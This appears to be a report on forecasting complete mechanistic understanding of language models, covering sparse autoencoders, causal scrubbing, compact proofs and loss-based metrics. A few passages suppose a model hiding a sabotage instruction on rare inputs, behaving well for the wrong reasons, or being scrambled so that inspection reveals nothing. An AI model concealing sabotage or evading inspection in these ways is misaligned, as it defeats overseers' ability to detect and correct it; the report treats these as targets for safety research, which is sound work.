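# Extrapolating progress metrics toward complete mechanistic understanding of language models

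## What is being measured, and why anyone wants a date

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and how they interact. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the work to turning a complicated compiled program back into readable source code. This report concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers write the procedure that trains such a model, but the training sets its billions of numerical parameters, so a company can sell a model that produces working software without being able to explain how the model does it.

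Some researchers hope to explain everything a language model computes, leaving out nothing that matters. They already publish numbers that look like progress toward that goal, and with a few years of such numbers, it is easy to extend the trend to a completion date. Whether that date means anything depends on what the numbers measure, and understanding what they measure requires a rough picture of the inside of a model.

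### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which interpretability researchers mostly describe using terms from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

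A lookup table first gives each token a list of numbers, its embedding. This is the starting content of the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, usually known by the initials MLP (multilayer perceptron). For token $i$ at layer $l$,

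$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l,$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ is what attention adds and $f$ is what the MLP adds. Nothing overwrites the stream. A layer can delete something only by adding its negative.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads running in parallel. For the current token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones. It then uses a matrix to transform the contents of the residual stream at those positions, takes their weighted sum, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Suppose the text is "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", and the tokens of the name are "D", "urs" and "ley". A head in an early layer adds to the stream at "urs" a record that the previous token was "D". A head in a later layer, working at the final "D", puts most of its weight on the position with that record,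 and its output makes "urs" more probable as the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found this two-head mechanism in transformers with two layers and no MLPs, and it remains one of the cleanest explanations in the field.

The MLP works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies the results by a second matrix, and adds the product back to the stream. The units in the middle are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as entries in the stream. Researchers call the neurons' outputs activations, and they use the same word for any number or list of numbers a network computes while processing an input.

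After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The loss on each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39. A model that assigned equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 on every prediction.

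### Why single neurons came to look unreadable

Studying a network neuron by neuron worked fairly well at first for image models. Researchers found neurons for curves, wheels and cars, and could show how the wheel neurons fed the car neuron. The method worked less well for language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic because it responds to several things with no evident connection. According to the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), attention heads are also polysemantic, and whole layers are too coarse a unit.

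*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed the explanation that most of the field then adopted. A feature here means a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activation space, though the paper considers three definitions without committing to any. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. So a network can store many more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. If this happens, each neuron takes part in many features and is hard to interpret, even though the features themselves are coherent.

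"Toy Models of Superposition" showed the effect in a tiny network that had to squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the trained network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

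Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, on each of its neighbours. The network can filter out a false reading that small. But when two features that are not neighbours are both active, the idle one between them registers at 0.62, while the two active ones register at only 0.19 each. The scheme therefore works only if features seldom occur together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the condition as far fewer active features at any moment than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features in total.

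Neurons can also become messy without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example that can be checked by hand. A model has one on-off neuron and four equally likely inputs, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's next token correctly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training on cross-entropy loss therefore favours the neuron that responds to two unrelated inputs, even though nothing is in superposition. Others have since attacked the superposition account directly, most prominently Cammarata (2026) in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

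### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

If the features do lie at odd angles to the neurons, someone has to find the angles. In 2023 several groups, among them Bricken and colleagues and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a second and much simpler network, which researchers train on stored activations of the first. It contains a dictionary of directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, usually many more than there are neurons, and each entry in the dictionary is a latent. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ the SAE computes a strength $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ for every latent, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation as

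$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

with $\mathbf{b}$ a fixed offset. Training penalises the squared error of the rebuilt activation and also the total of the strengths. The second penalty is what keeps most latents at zero.

In this example with invented numbers, a layer has three neurons, and the dictionary has six latents and no offset. On one token, the SAE assigns a strength of 5 to latent A, which has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a strength of 2 to latent B, which has direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). It assigns zero to the other four.

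| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| From latent A (strength 5) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| From latent B (strength 2) | 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Remainder | 1.6 | −1.2 | 0.9 |

Suppose latent A is active on Arabic text and latent B is active inside quotation marks. Then the token is probably part of an Arabic quotation. Nobody could have learned this from neuron 2 alone, because both latents contribute to that neuron's value. The bottom row is the part of the activation that the dictionary misses. Its squared length is 4.81, about 11 percent of the whole activation's 43.41. Researchers compute the same ratio over many tokens, measuring from the average activation, and call it the fraction of variance unexplained. This is not the share of the model's *performance* that is missing, because later layers can depend heavily on something in a small remainder.

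The Arabic latent has a real counterpart. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and they studied the one with 4,096 most closely. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens on which one of those latents is active. Removing that latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. They also searched for a neuron that responded to Arabic script as the latent did, but the closest match they found had only one Arabic example among its top twenty.

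Results on larger models were harder to interpret. Anthropic, where Bricken and colleagues worked, later extracted over 30 million features from a mid-sized commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Its chief executive thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more (Amodei 2025, *The Urgency of Interpretability*). That would put the share found at 3 percent or less, but this percentage rests on a guess. Rai and colleagues also list the concern that some latents may reflect patterns in the data but go unused by the model. By 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten was describing a general disappointment, because different teams had produced different dictionaries for the same model, and a latent that seemed to mean "God" might fire on any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Anthropic still uses SAEs to investigate misbehaviour in its models.

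### Why a date matters

Partial understanding is useful, but some plans need complete understanding. One is enumerative safety, which Rai and colleagues describe as listing all of a model's features and inspecting those related to dangerous capabilities or intentions. A list of 97 percent of the features cannot rule out danger in the missing 3 percent. Such a programme is worth a great deal if it finishes before very capable AI arrives, and much less if it finishes after companies have deployed the systems it should have checked. Suppose, for illustration, that complete understanding is worth 100 if it comes in time and 10 if it comes late. Someone who gives it a 50 percent chance of coming in time should then value the programme at 55, and someone who gives it 5 percent should value it at 14.5. Most of the disagreement about whether to fund the programme would therefore be about dates.

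Amodei called this a race between interpretability and model intelligence. In April 2025 he bet on a reliable diagnostic scan for AI within five to ten years, but expected that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He also said that partial progress helps, because each advance makes it easier to find faults in a model. If he is right, the finishing date matters less and the order of the intermediate results matters more. The main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was historically to understand models fully, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

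### What the published numbers count

Anyone forecasting complete understanding can use four main metrics. Unexplained loss is the rise in a model's cross-entropy loss when researchers replace its real activations with an SAE's reconstructions. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting a single SAE of that time usually hurt the model as much as removing over 90% of its training compute. Attribution graph coverage is the share of prompts for which researchers can draw a satisfactory diagram of how features caused one another and the output. They generally first replace parts of the model with interpretable imitations, as nuppal (2026) does with the small model GPT-2 in *Tracing Feature Circuits*. The share of neurons described is the fraction for which a person or another AI system can give a description of the neuron's function that holds up when checked. The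 scale of the models studied has grown from two-layer toy models in 2021 to models with trillions of parameters in 2026.

These measures are in different units, and researchers don't seem to have agreed on how to combine them or which one to use. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether their SAEs were working, found nothing satisfactory, and instead used several measures and inspected the features directly. Rai and colleagues call the field's evaluation methods ad hoc and its proposed benchmarks insufficient. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, replied to Bushnaq in 2024 that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality".

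In October 2026, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center answered that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top-tier models, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The two figures differ by a factor of about 9,000. They need not contradict each other, since the first is a share of neurons and the second is a share of "inner workings", whose unit is unclear. But they give a forecaster almost no help in estimating how much work remains until someone defines what 100 percent would mean.

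## Deciding what would count as complete understanding

Forecasting progress toward complete understanding requires a definition of "complete" that an outsider could check, and the field hasn't agreed on one. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) argues that interpretability studies rarely share theoretical foundations and often leave the basic units of a mechanism undefined. Researchers have proposed or implied at least four criteria for complete understanding. A model could meet one and fail another, even though the criteria can sound equivalent.

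| Finish line | Test that would show it | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| An interpretable replacement | Swap the model's parts for interpretable versions, and the loss stays the same | Anyone who has read the replacement |
| A correct causal account | On a stated distribution of inputs, scramble everything the account treats as irrelevant, and behaviour stays the same | Inputs outside the distribution, or too rare to turn up in a test |
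| A proof or estimate from the weights | Derive a tight bound on performance, or an accurate average output, more cheaply than by running the model on many inputs | An explanation that a person could follow |
| Reconstruction by hand | People write or edit the algorithm themselves and correctly predict the result | A match between their algorithm and the trained one |

### A replacement with the same loss

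To test a replacement, researchers run it and the original on the same text and compare their cross-entropy losses. The hard part is deciding how close the losses must be, which Neel Nanda debated with sceptics in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. The usual score is 0 percent when a component's output is replaced by its average and 100 percent when the component is intact. The sceptics objected that nearly everything interesting about a strong model lies at the very top of this scale, because even GPT-2 small, a weak model from 2019, gets most of the way to GPT-4. One of them roughly estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98 percent of GPT-4's performance, measured from a baseline of simple word statistics, describes something no better than GPT-3.5.

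Suppose, for example, that guessing from word frequencies gives a loss of 7.0 and the intact model has a loss of 2.0. An explanation that recovers 98 percent of the gap has a loss of 2.1. The small remaining difference of 0.1 could come from all the abilities that the previous generation of models lacked. The explanation might fully cover how the model handles grammar without covering how it plans at all.

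Nanda doubted that explanations need to reach 99 percent to be useful. He thought much of the safety-relevant difference between two generations of models came from a few places where the newer model is right and the older one wrong, and that some of the lost performance might come from the swap being done crudely. But he also thought that enumerative safety, the plan of listing every feature, would need about 99.9 percent. If the important differences are in a few places, an average over all tokens is a poor way to find them, which seems to be a further problem for this criterion.

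A perfect score would not settle whether a replacement is interpretable, since an exact copy of the model would also match its loss. A replacement built from sparse autoencoders could have tens of millions of latents, like the 30 million features that Anthropic extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet. A person who read one latent description a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to read 30 million, and would still not know how the latents interact.

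### Testing a causal account by resampling

A causal account has to describe the steps by which the model gets its answer. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave the clearest early procedure for scoring such an account. The researcher first writes the explanation as a small diagram of a computation and matches each box to a part of the network. Anything left out of the diagram is supposed to be irrelevant.

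The procedure then works back from the output towards the input. It replaces the activation of each part that matches a box with the activation from another input, chosen at random from those that would give the box the same value. For a part that the diagram leaves out, it uses the activation from any random input. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before with all these swaps made together.

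Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the explanation is that it checks whether the first or the second is greater than 3. Part A is supposed to check the first number. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input should work as well as its activation on the other. The procedure runs the network on (5, 6, 7) but inserts A's activation from (8, 0, 4). If A also encodes how large the first number is, and later parts use this, performance falls and the explanation gets a lower score. Redwood preferred real activations from other inputs to zeros or averages, which can put a network into states it never normally enters.

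The companion post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied the test to induction, the two-head mechanism that completes "Dursley", in a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. The researchers used web text ending in tokens after which induction often helps. The intact model's loss on this text was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received unrelated text instead. An explanation of these heads therefore has to account for a difference of 0.053.

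| Explanation of the induction heads | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account: one head records the previous token, the induction head matches and copies | 35% |
| Also allow the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Also allow matching on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Also leave four first-layer heads unscrambled when the induction heads search for a match | 91% |
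| Scramble these again, but treat three of them as always attending to the current token when forming the search query | 86% |

The loss is about 0.194 under the standard account and about 0.167 under the last version. The researchers preferred the last version to the one that scored 91 percent because it makes more specific claims about what the heads do. Scores tend to rise as an explanation becomes vaguer. An explanation in which everything matters permits no swaps and scores 100 percent, so a definition of complete understanding based on scrubbing needs to set a standard for specificity as well as a score.

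Redwood Research also described ways a wrong explanation can pass. If two features nearly always occur together in the test text, the procedure cannot show which one the network detects. A network may also contain one part that promotes an answer and another that suppresses it when it would be wrong. On text where the answer is always right, leaving the second part out of the explanation can improve the score. The post *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* argued that the method cannot distinguish between explanations with identical input-output behaviour. A commenter replied that the method can often tell one sorting algorithm from another, provided the explanation breaks the algorithm into steps.

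Rare inputs are a harder problem because they barely affect the average loss. Suppose an account is right except on one token in a million, where it adds 10 to the loss. The average loss rises by only 0.00001, too little to notice, yet the account could be missing a hidden instruction to sabotage something. Being right on every input from a stated distribution is a much stronger condition than having a good average over a sample from it, and scrubbing measures only the average.

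Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, came to doubt its numbers, writing in the comments, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He also said the results had helped persuade Redwood to give up interpretability research, and that he thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of anything larger than a toy model.

### Proving or estimating what a model does

A proof covers rare inputs by construction. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has about 8,300 parameters and a single attention head, which gives each number roughly 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies the number it attends to most.

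Without knowing a model's mechanism, one can prove its accuracy only by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Someone who knows the mechanism can group inputs and check far fewer cases.

| Proof strategy | Average accuracy proved | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Use more of the mechanism | 70.2% | about 2 million |

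The shorter proofs lose accuracy because the explanation is incomplete. A proof must assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, and Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors compound as they pass from one component to the next. With enough components the bound becomes worthless, even if the errors matter little in practice. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nevertheless recommends compact proofs for grading any mechanistic explanation, since the tightness of the bound measures the explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof measures its simplicity. An outsider could check such a grade mechanically. But if tight bounds are this hard to prove for a model that finds the largest of four numbers, they seem very far off for a frontier model.

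The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Jacob Hilton works, has relaxed the requirement from a proof to an estimate. ARC's *Competing with sampling* aims to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would, using the same amount of computation. The estimate has to be "mechanistic", a word ARC hasn't formally defined. It roughly means deducing the answer from the network's structure, without assuming that unseen inputs resemble those already seen.

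ARC gives an example of how this could help. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, and each has a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is $10^{-18}$, so the catastrophe would barely affect an average loss, and observing it directly would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each separately, with about 3 million runs in total.

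ARC has made this work for untrained networks. For MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and random weights, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that in some cases match the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. The method never runs the network, but it depends on the weights being random, and training adds the structure that people want to explain. ARC hopes to supply that structure to the estimator as advice. In a 2026 overview, one ARC researcher admitted that they do not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. The researcher also warned that someone could in principle scramble a trained network so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its weights would reveal anything beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC's response is to follow the structure as it forms during training.

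*The limited upside of interpretability* objects to the whole idea of predicting a network without running it. It argues that advanced AI will probably be "computationally irreducible", meaning that the most efficient way to learn what the system will do is to run it. A commenter replied that nobody can predict the next move of the game-playing program AlphaZero without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. That reply works for coarse predictions, such as an average or a failure rate, but is much less help if the goal is to predict every output.

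### Rebuilding the algorithm, and what small models show

Any of these criteria would be easiest to check on a very small model. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. The largest network that ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 parameters.

ARC's standard for full understanding is called surprise accounting. Training selects one set of weights out of a vast number, and the strength of that selection can be expressed in bits. The surprise left by an explanation is also counted in bits. It includes every fact about the weights that someone had to check and could not have expected, plus whatever is still surprising about the model's accuracy given the explanation. A model is fully understood when this total is no more than the bits of selection.

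The 10-parameter model takes two numbers and outputs the position of the smaller one, making about one error in 13,000. ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the output follows a simple linear formula. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights took 14 bits, and comparing coefficients in four of the regions took 4. The two remaining regions accounted for 22 bits, because in each one a pair of coefficients had to agree to within about one part in 2,048. ARC thinks the total of 40 bits plausibly matches the selection done by training. The explanation also predicts the error rate almost exactly. But checking region by region doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

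The 32-parameter model finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5 percent accuracy, and ARC needed approximate symmetries to keep its explanation short. The next model ARC studied in depth has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. ARC worked out that 5 of its 16 neurons track quantities such as the largest number so far, excluding a recent one. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that ARC could not analyze in the same way. ARC also has not accounted for the errors in its approximations, and it could not use what it knew to estimate the model's accuracy adequately.

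However, ARC used the same idea to design a better model by hand, a network with 22 neurons that gets 99 percent of answers right. This meets a loose reading of the fourth finish line, but the two networks do not compute the same thing, because the hand-built one must be right on at least 3.7 percent of inputs where the trained one is wrong. ARC had found an algorithm for the task, but most of the trained model's neurons have no known counterpart in it. A stricter test would require people to edit the trained weights and predict how the model's answers, including its mistakes, change.

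Explanations of other small models also leave some performance unexplained. Redwood Research's account of a transformer that checks whether brackets balance recovered 88 percent of performance with one pair of its three claims and 72 percent with all three. A commenter on Redwood's post found that published explanations of networks doing modular arithmetic held up quite well. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the best example Nanda could offer from a real language model was one attention head in GPT-2 small, which lowers the probability of repeating certain earlier words. That description recovered 77 percent of the head's effect on the loss, and a more specific version recovered 30 to 40 percent.

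None of these fully explains even a small language model. ARC argues that researchers probably won't fully understand models with billions of parameters until they find models with a few hundred easy to understand, which fits Hilton's very low estimate of how much anyone understands about frontier models. A trillion-parameter model is about 30 billion times larger than the largest one ARC more or less understands, though difficulty may not grow in proportion to size, and tiny networks may pack their computations unusually tightly.

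### Understanding that only a tool holds

ARC doesn't expect people to read its explanations. It imagines them written in a formal language, and possibly as long and incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm would use them to produce the estimates. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability. Redwood was also interested in uses that don't require a human reader, such as comparing the structure of two explanations to detect whether an untrusted model is behaving well for the wrong reasons.

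Whether understanding held by a tool counts should depend on what an outsider can check without trusting the tool. A simple program can verify a proof. An estimate is harder to check, because an outsider can test the estimator on events common enough to observe but can't confirm a probability of $10^{-18}$ by experiment. If an AI system writes ten million descriptions of latents and reports that the job is complete, the outsider has to fall back on measuring losses and scrambling activations. It seems reasonable to count tool-held understanding towards the proof-or-estimate finish line but not towards reconstruction by hand, and to give the two separate dates.

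### Detecting most problems

Many published goals are weaker than any of the four. Amodei's goal for 2027 is for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably. One could test this by planting flaws in models and counting how many an investigating team finds. A team could find nine out of ten without knowing how the model translates French or adds numbers. Nanda thought that explaining an important part of a behaviour, or just the gist, may be useful. Shlegeris wanted researchers to judge their methods by practical tasks instead of by how faithful the explanations are.

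Success at detecting problems is a poor measure of how much of a model remains unexplained, and a high score for explanation does not guarantee that problems will be detected. Forecasters should therefore not use the date when most problems can be detected as the date of complete understanding.

For large models, the available metrics mostly measure the loss of a replacement, so a forecaster has to start from those. Any date they give for complete understanding will tend to be too early, because matching the model's loss on ordinary text is only one part of a correct causal account of its behaviour on that text, and it is the part researchers already know how to measure.

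## Measuring how much performance an interpretable approximation loses

To find out how well an autoencoder can stand in for part of a model, researchers run the model on the same text three times. The first run is a normal one and gives the intact loss. In the second, they take the activation at one layer for every token, pass it through the sparse autoencoder, and put the reconstruction back in place of the original, so that the later layers have to work with the reconstruction. In the third, they damage the layer on purpose, usually by setting its activations to zero. Many papers then report the loss recovered,

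$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{damaged}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{damaged}} - L_{\text{intact}}},$$

which is 100 percent if the reconstruction does no harm and 0 percent if it is as bad as the zeros.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the sceptics in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, gives an example in which a model's loss is 2 when intact, 3 with the autoencoder inserted and 13 when damaged. The autoencoder removes 10 of the 11 points of loss that the damage adds, or about 91 percent. But inserting it into the intact model lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token from 13.5 percent to 5 percent, a severe loss of ability. The score is high because the damaged model is so bad. Its loss of 13 is worse than the 10.8 of a model that gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

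### Converting a loss into training compute

Equivalent compute is a more demanding measure. It is the training compute that would give an ordinary model the same loss as the model with the autoencoder inserted. Loss falls slowly and fairly predictably as developers spend more compute on training. Suppose it falls as compute to the power 0.05, so that $L = aC^{-0.05}$ for some constant $a$. The intact model in Greenblatt's example then used

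$$\left(\frac{3}{2}\right)^{1/0.05} = 1.5^{20} \approx 3{,}300$$

times as much compute as an ordinary model with a loss of 3. An autoencoder that recovers 91 percent of the loss has left the model performing as if it had received 0.03 percent of its training.

The exponent here is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. With 0.04 instead of 0.05, the factor would be about 25,000. The formula also assumes that enough compute could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Text is partly unpredictable, so researchers often write $L = E + aC^{-\alpha}$, where the floor $E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. The floor's effect on Greenblatt's example depends on what happens to the exponent, as these illustrative figures show.

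| Assumed floor | Compute factor, exponent kept at 0.05 | Compute factor, exponent raised to keep the curve's slope at a loss of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| 1.0 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 billion | 240 |

The last column is probably closer to what a forecaster would get, because a curve fitted to real models has to match how fast loss is falling near those models, and a higher floor then requires a larger exponent. Even so, the factor varies more than tenfold. The choice of floor matters much less for a good reconstruction. If the autoencoder raised the loss from 2.0 to 2.1, the three versions in the last column would give factors of 2.7, 2.6 and 2.5.

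One can build the curve from a single training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes recording a baseline model's loss throughout training, fitting a power law to it, and inverting the fit to find the training step at which the baseline would have had a given loss. Dividing step counts then gives a compute ratio. The fit leaves out the floor so that every positive loss has an equivalent training step, but this choice is for convenience and isn't evidence that there is no floor.

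The same rise in loss does more damage when the starting loss is lower. Bushnaq made this point in 2024 by comparing a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 with one from 4.5 to 5.0. On the curve with no floor and an exponent of 0.05, the first is equivalent to a 315-fold cut in compute and the second to an 8-fold cut. So if autoencoders kept adding the same amount to the loss while the underlying models improved, interpretability would be falling behind.

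### What the GPT-4 autoencoder lost

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues published the best-known conversion in June 2024 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which describes an autoencoder with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4. They trained it on residual stream activations from 40 billion tokens, taken five-sixths of the way through the network.

The usual penalty on the total strength of the latents also shrinks the active ones, so Gao and colleagues replaced it with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token and sets all others to zero. They also tried to reduce the number of dead latents, which stop activating during training and waste capacity. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents died in some tests. They set each latent's initial reading direction equal to its writing direction and added a training term that trains dead latents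 to reconstruct the remaining error. Only 7 percent of the latents in the largest autoencoder were dead.

On the usual measure, which uses a zero baseline, this autoencoder recovered 98.2 percent of the loss. But with the autoencoder inserted, GPT-4 had the loss expected of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. Gao and colleagues proposed the compute measure because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a very poor explanation can score well against that baseline.

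The two numbers are more consistent than they seem. With Greenblatt's invented losses of 13 and 2, recovering 98.2 percent would leave a loss of about 2.2. On the curve with no floor, that loss would correspond to 15 percent of the compute, which is not far from 10 percent.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published the same conversion for a later frontier model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report the closest result, for a very small model, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They knew of no method besides the GPT-4 autoencoder for which anyone had reported the figure. Their own method, developed at the interpretability company Goodfire, splits a model's weight matrices into simple pieces, whereas an autoencoder splits activations. A second network predicts which pieces the model needs for each token. They applied the method to a four-layer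 language model with 67 million parameters, leaving only the embedding matrices whole. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

| Pieces left in the model | Loss | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with a predicted importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
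| Only pieces with a predicted importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 82 percent figure is mainly a check that the pieces add up to something close to the original weights. The lower rows test whether a short list of pieces per token is enough, so they are the ones to compare with an autoencoder. Assuming no floor, the last three rows imply exponents between 0.036 and 0.043, which is a rough check on the exponent assumed above.

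Comparing 8 to 27 percent for a whole model with 10 percent for one layer of GPT-4 may overstate the improvement, because a model of 67 million parameters has far fewer abilities to lose. The measures also differ slightly. Bushnaq and colleagues looked up the point in the model's own training run at which it had the same loss as the approximation, while Gao and colleagues referred to the compute needed to train a comparable model. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the comparison assumes both original models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

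The researchers also searched for the most harmful way to leave supposedly unneeded pieces partly switched on. A 20-step search moved the model's predictions a moderate distance from the originals, and a 160-step search ruined them. Judged as a correct causal account, even this small model's decomposition is therefore far from complete, though they doubt that robustness to every such attack is desirable.

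There are now two published figures, from different methods applied to models of vastly different sizes. No trend line can come out of that.

### Choices that change the number

The damaged baseline is the easiest choice to change. A researcher can insert the layer's average activation instead of zeros, which usually does less harm. If this lowered the damaged loss in Greenblatt's example from 13 to 7, the same autoencoder would recover 80 percent instead of 91. Zeros remain common, and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both use them. Using zeros makes new results comparable with older ones, and researchers don't have to decide what text to average over. The choice doesn't affect how two autoencoders at the same layer of the same model rank, since it only rescales their scores, but it matters a great deal for forecasting because it changes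 how far those scores are from 100 percent.

The percentage of loss recovered also depends on where the autoencoder is placed. An autoencoder on the residual stream has to rebuild the sum of everything the earlier layers have added, so its errors affect nearly all of the model's work on that token so far. An autoencoder on an MLP's output has to rebuild only one addition, and the rest of the stream is unchanged. Suppose zeroing one MLP raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10, and using its autoencoder raises the loss to 2.02. That autoencoder recovers 80 percent. If zeroing the residual stream raises the loss to 13, an autoencoder there that also raises the loss to 2.02 recovers 99.8 percent.

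Most published scores come from inserting one autoencoder at a time. A complete explanation would have to replace every layer at once, and the errors could add up. In a hypothetical 20-layer model, the loss is 2 before any autoencoder is inserted, and each autoencoder alone adds 0.05. Inserting one would be equivalent to cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.6. If the errors simply added, inserting all 20 would raise the loss to 3, which is equivalent to cutting the training compute by a factor of 3,300.

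*ReSAE* (2026) reports a test of this kind on the open model Pythia-1.4B. With four layers replaced, the loss rose from 2.260 to 2.398 in the best case. On the curve with no floor and an exponent of 0.05, training a model to the higher loss would take about 31 percent of the original compute. Each autoencoder in this test still received the unaltered activation. Results were worse when later autoencoders received activations that earlier ones had already altered, as they would in a full replacement.

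The last major choice is which text to use for the test. Gao and colleagues used 64-token passages throughout and noted that these are probably too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. Their 10 percent figure therefore leaves out anything that depends on tracking a long document or program. Web text also contains many tokens that a weak model predicts nearly as well as a strong one.

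Testing on hard tasks avoids some of this. Suppose GPT-3.5 solves half as many programming problems as GPT-4. An explanation that preserved 80 percent of GPT-4's accuracy would have to include something GPT-3.5 lacks, which a score on web text can't guarantee. Greenblatt accepted this argument but expected keeping 80 percent of the accuracy to be much harder than recovering 80 percent of the loss. A researcher who wants to explain only one narrow task can reasonably ignore damage to performance on other tasks, but a forecast of complete understanding must account for it.

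### Whether the size of an error predicts the harm

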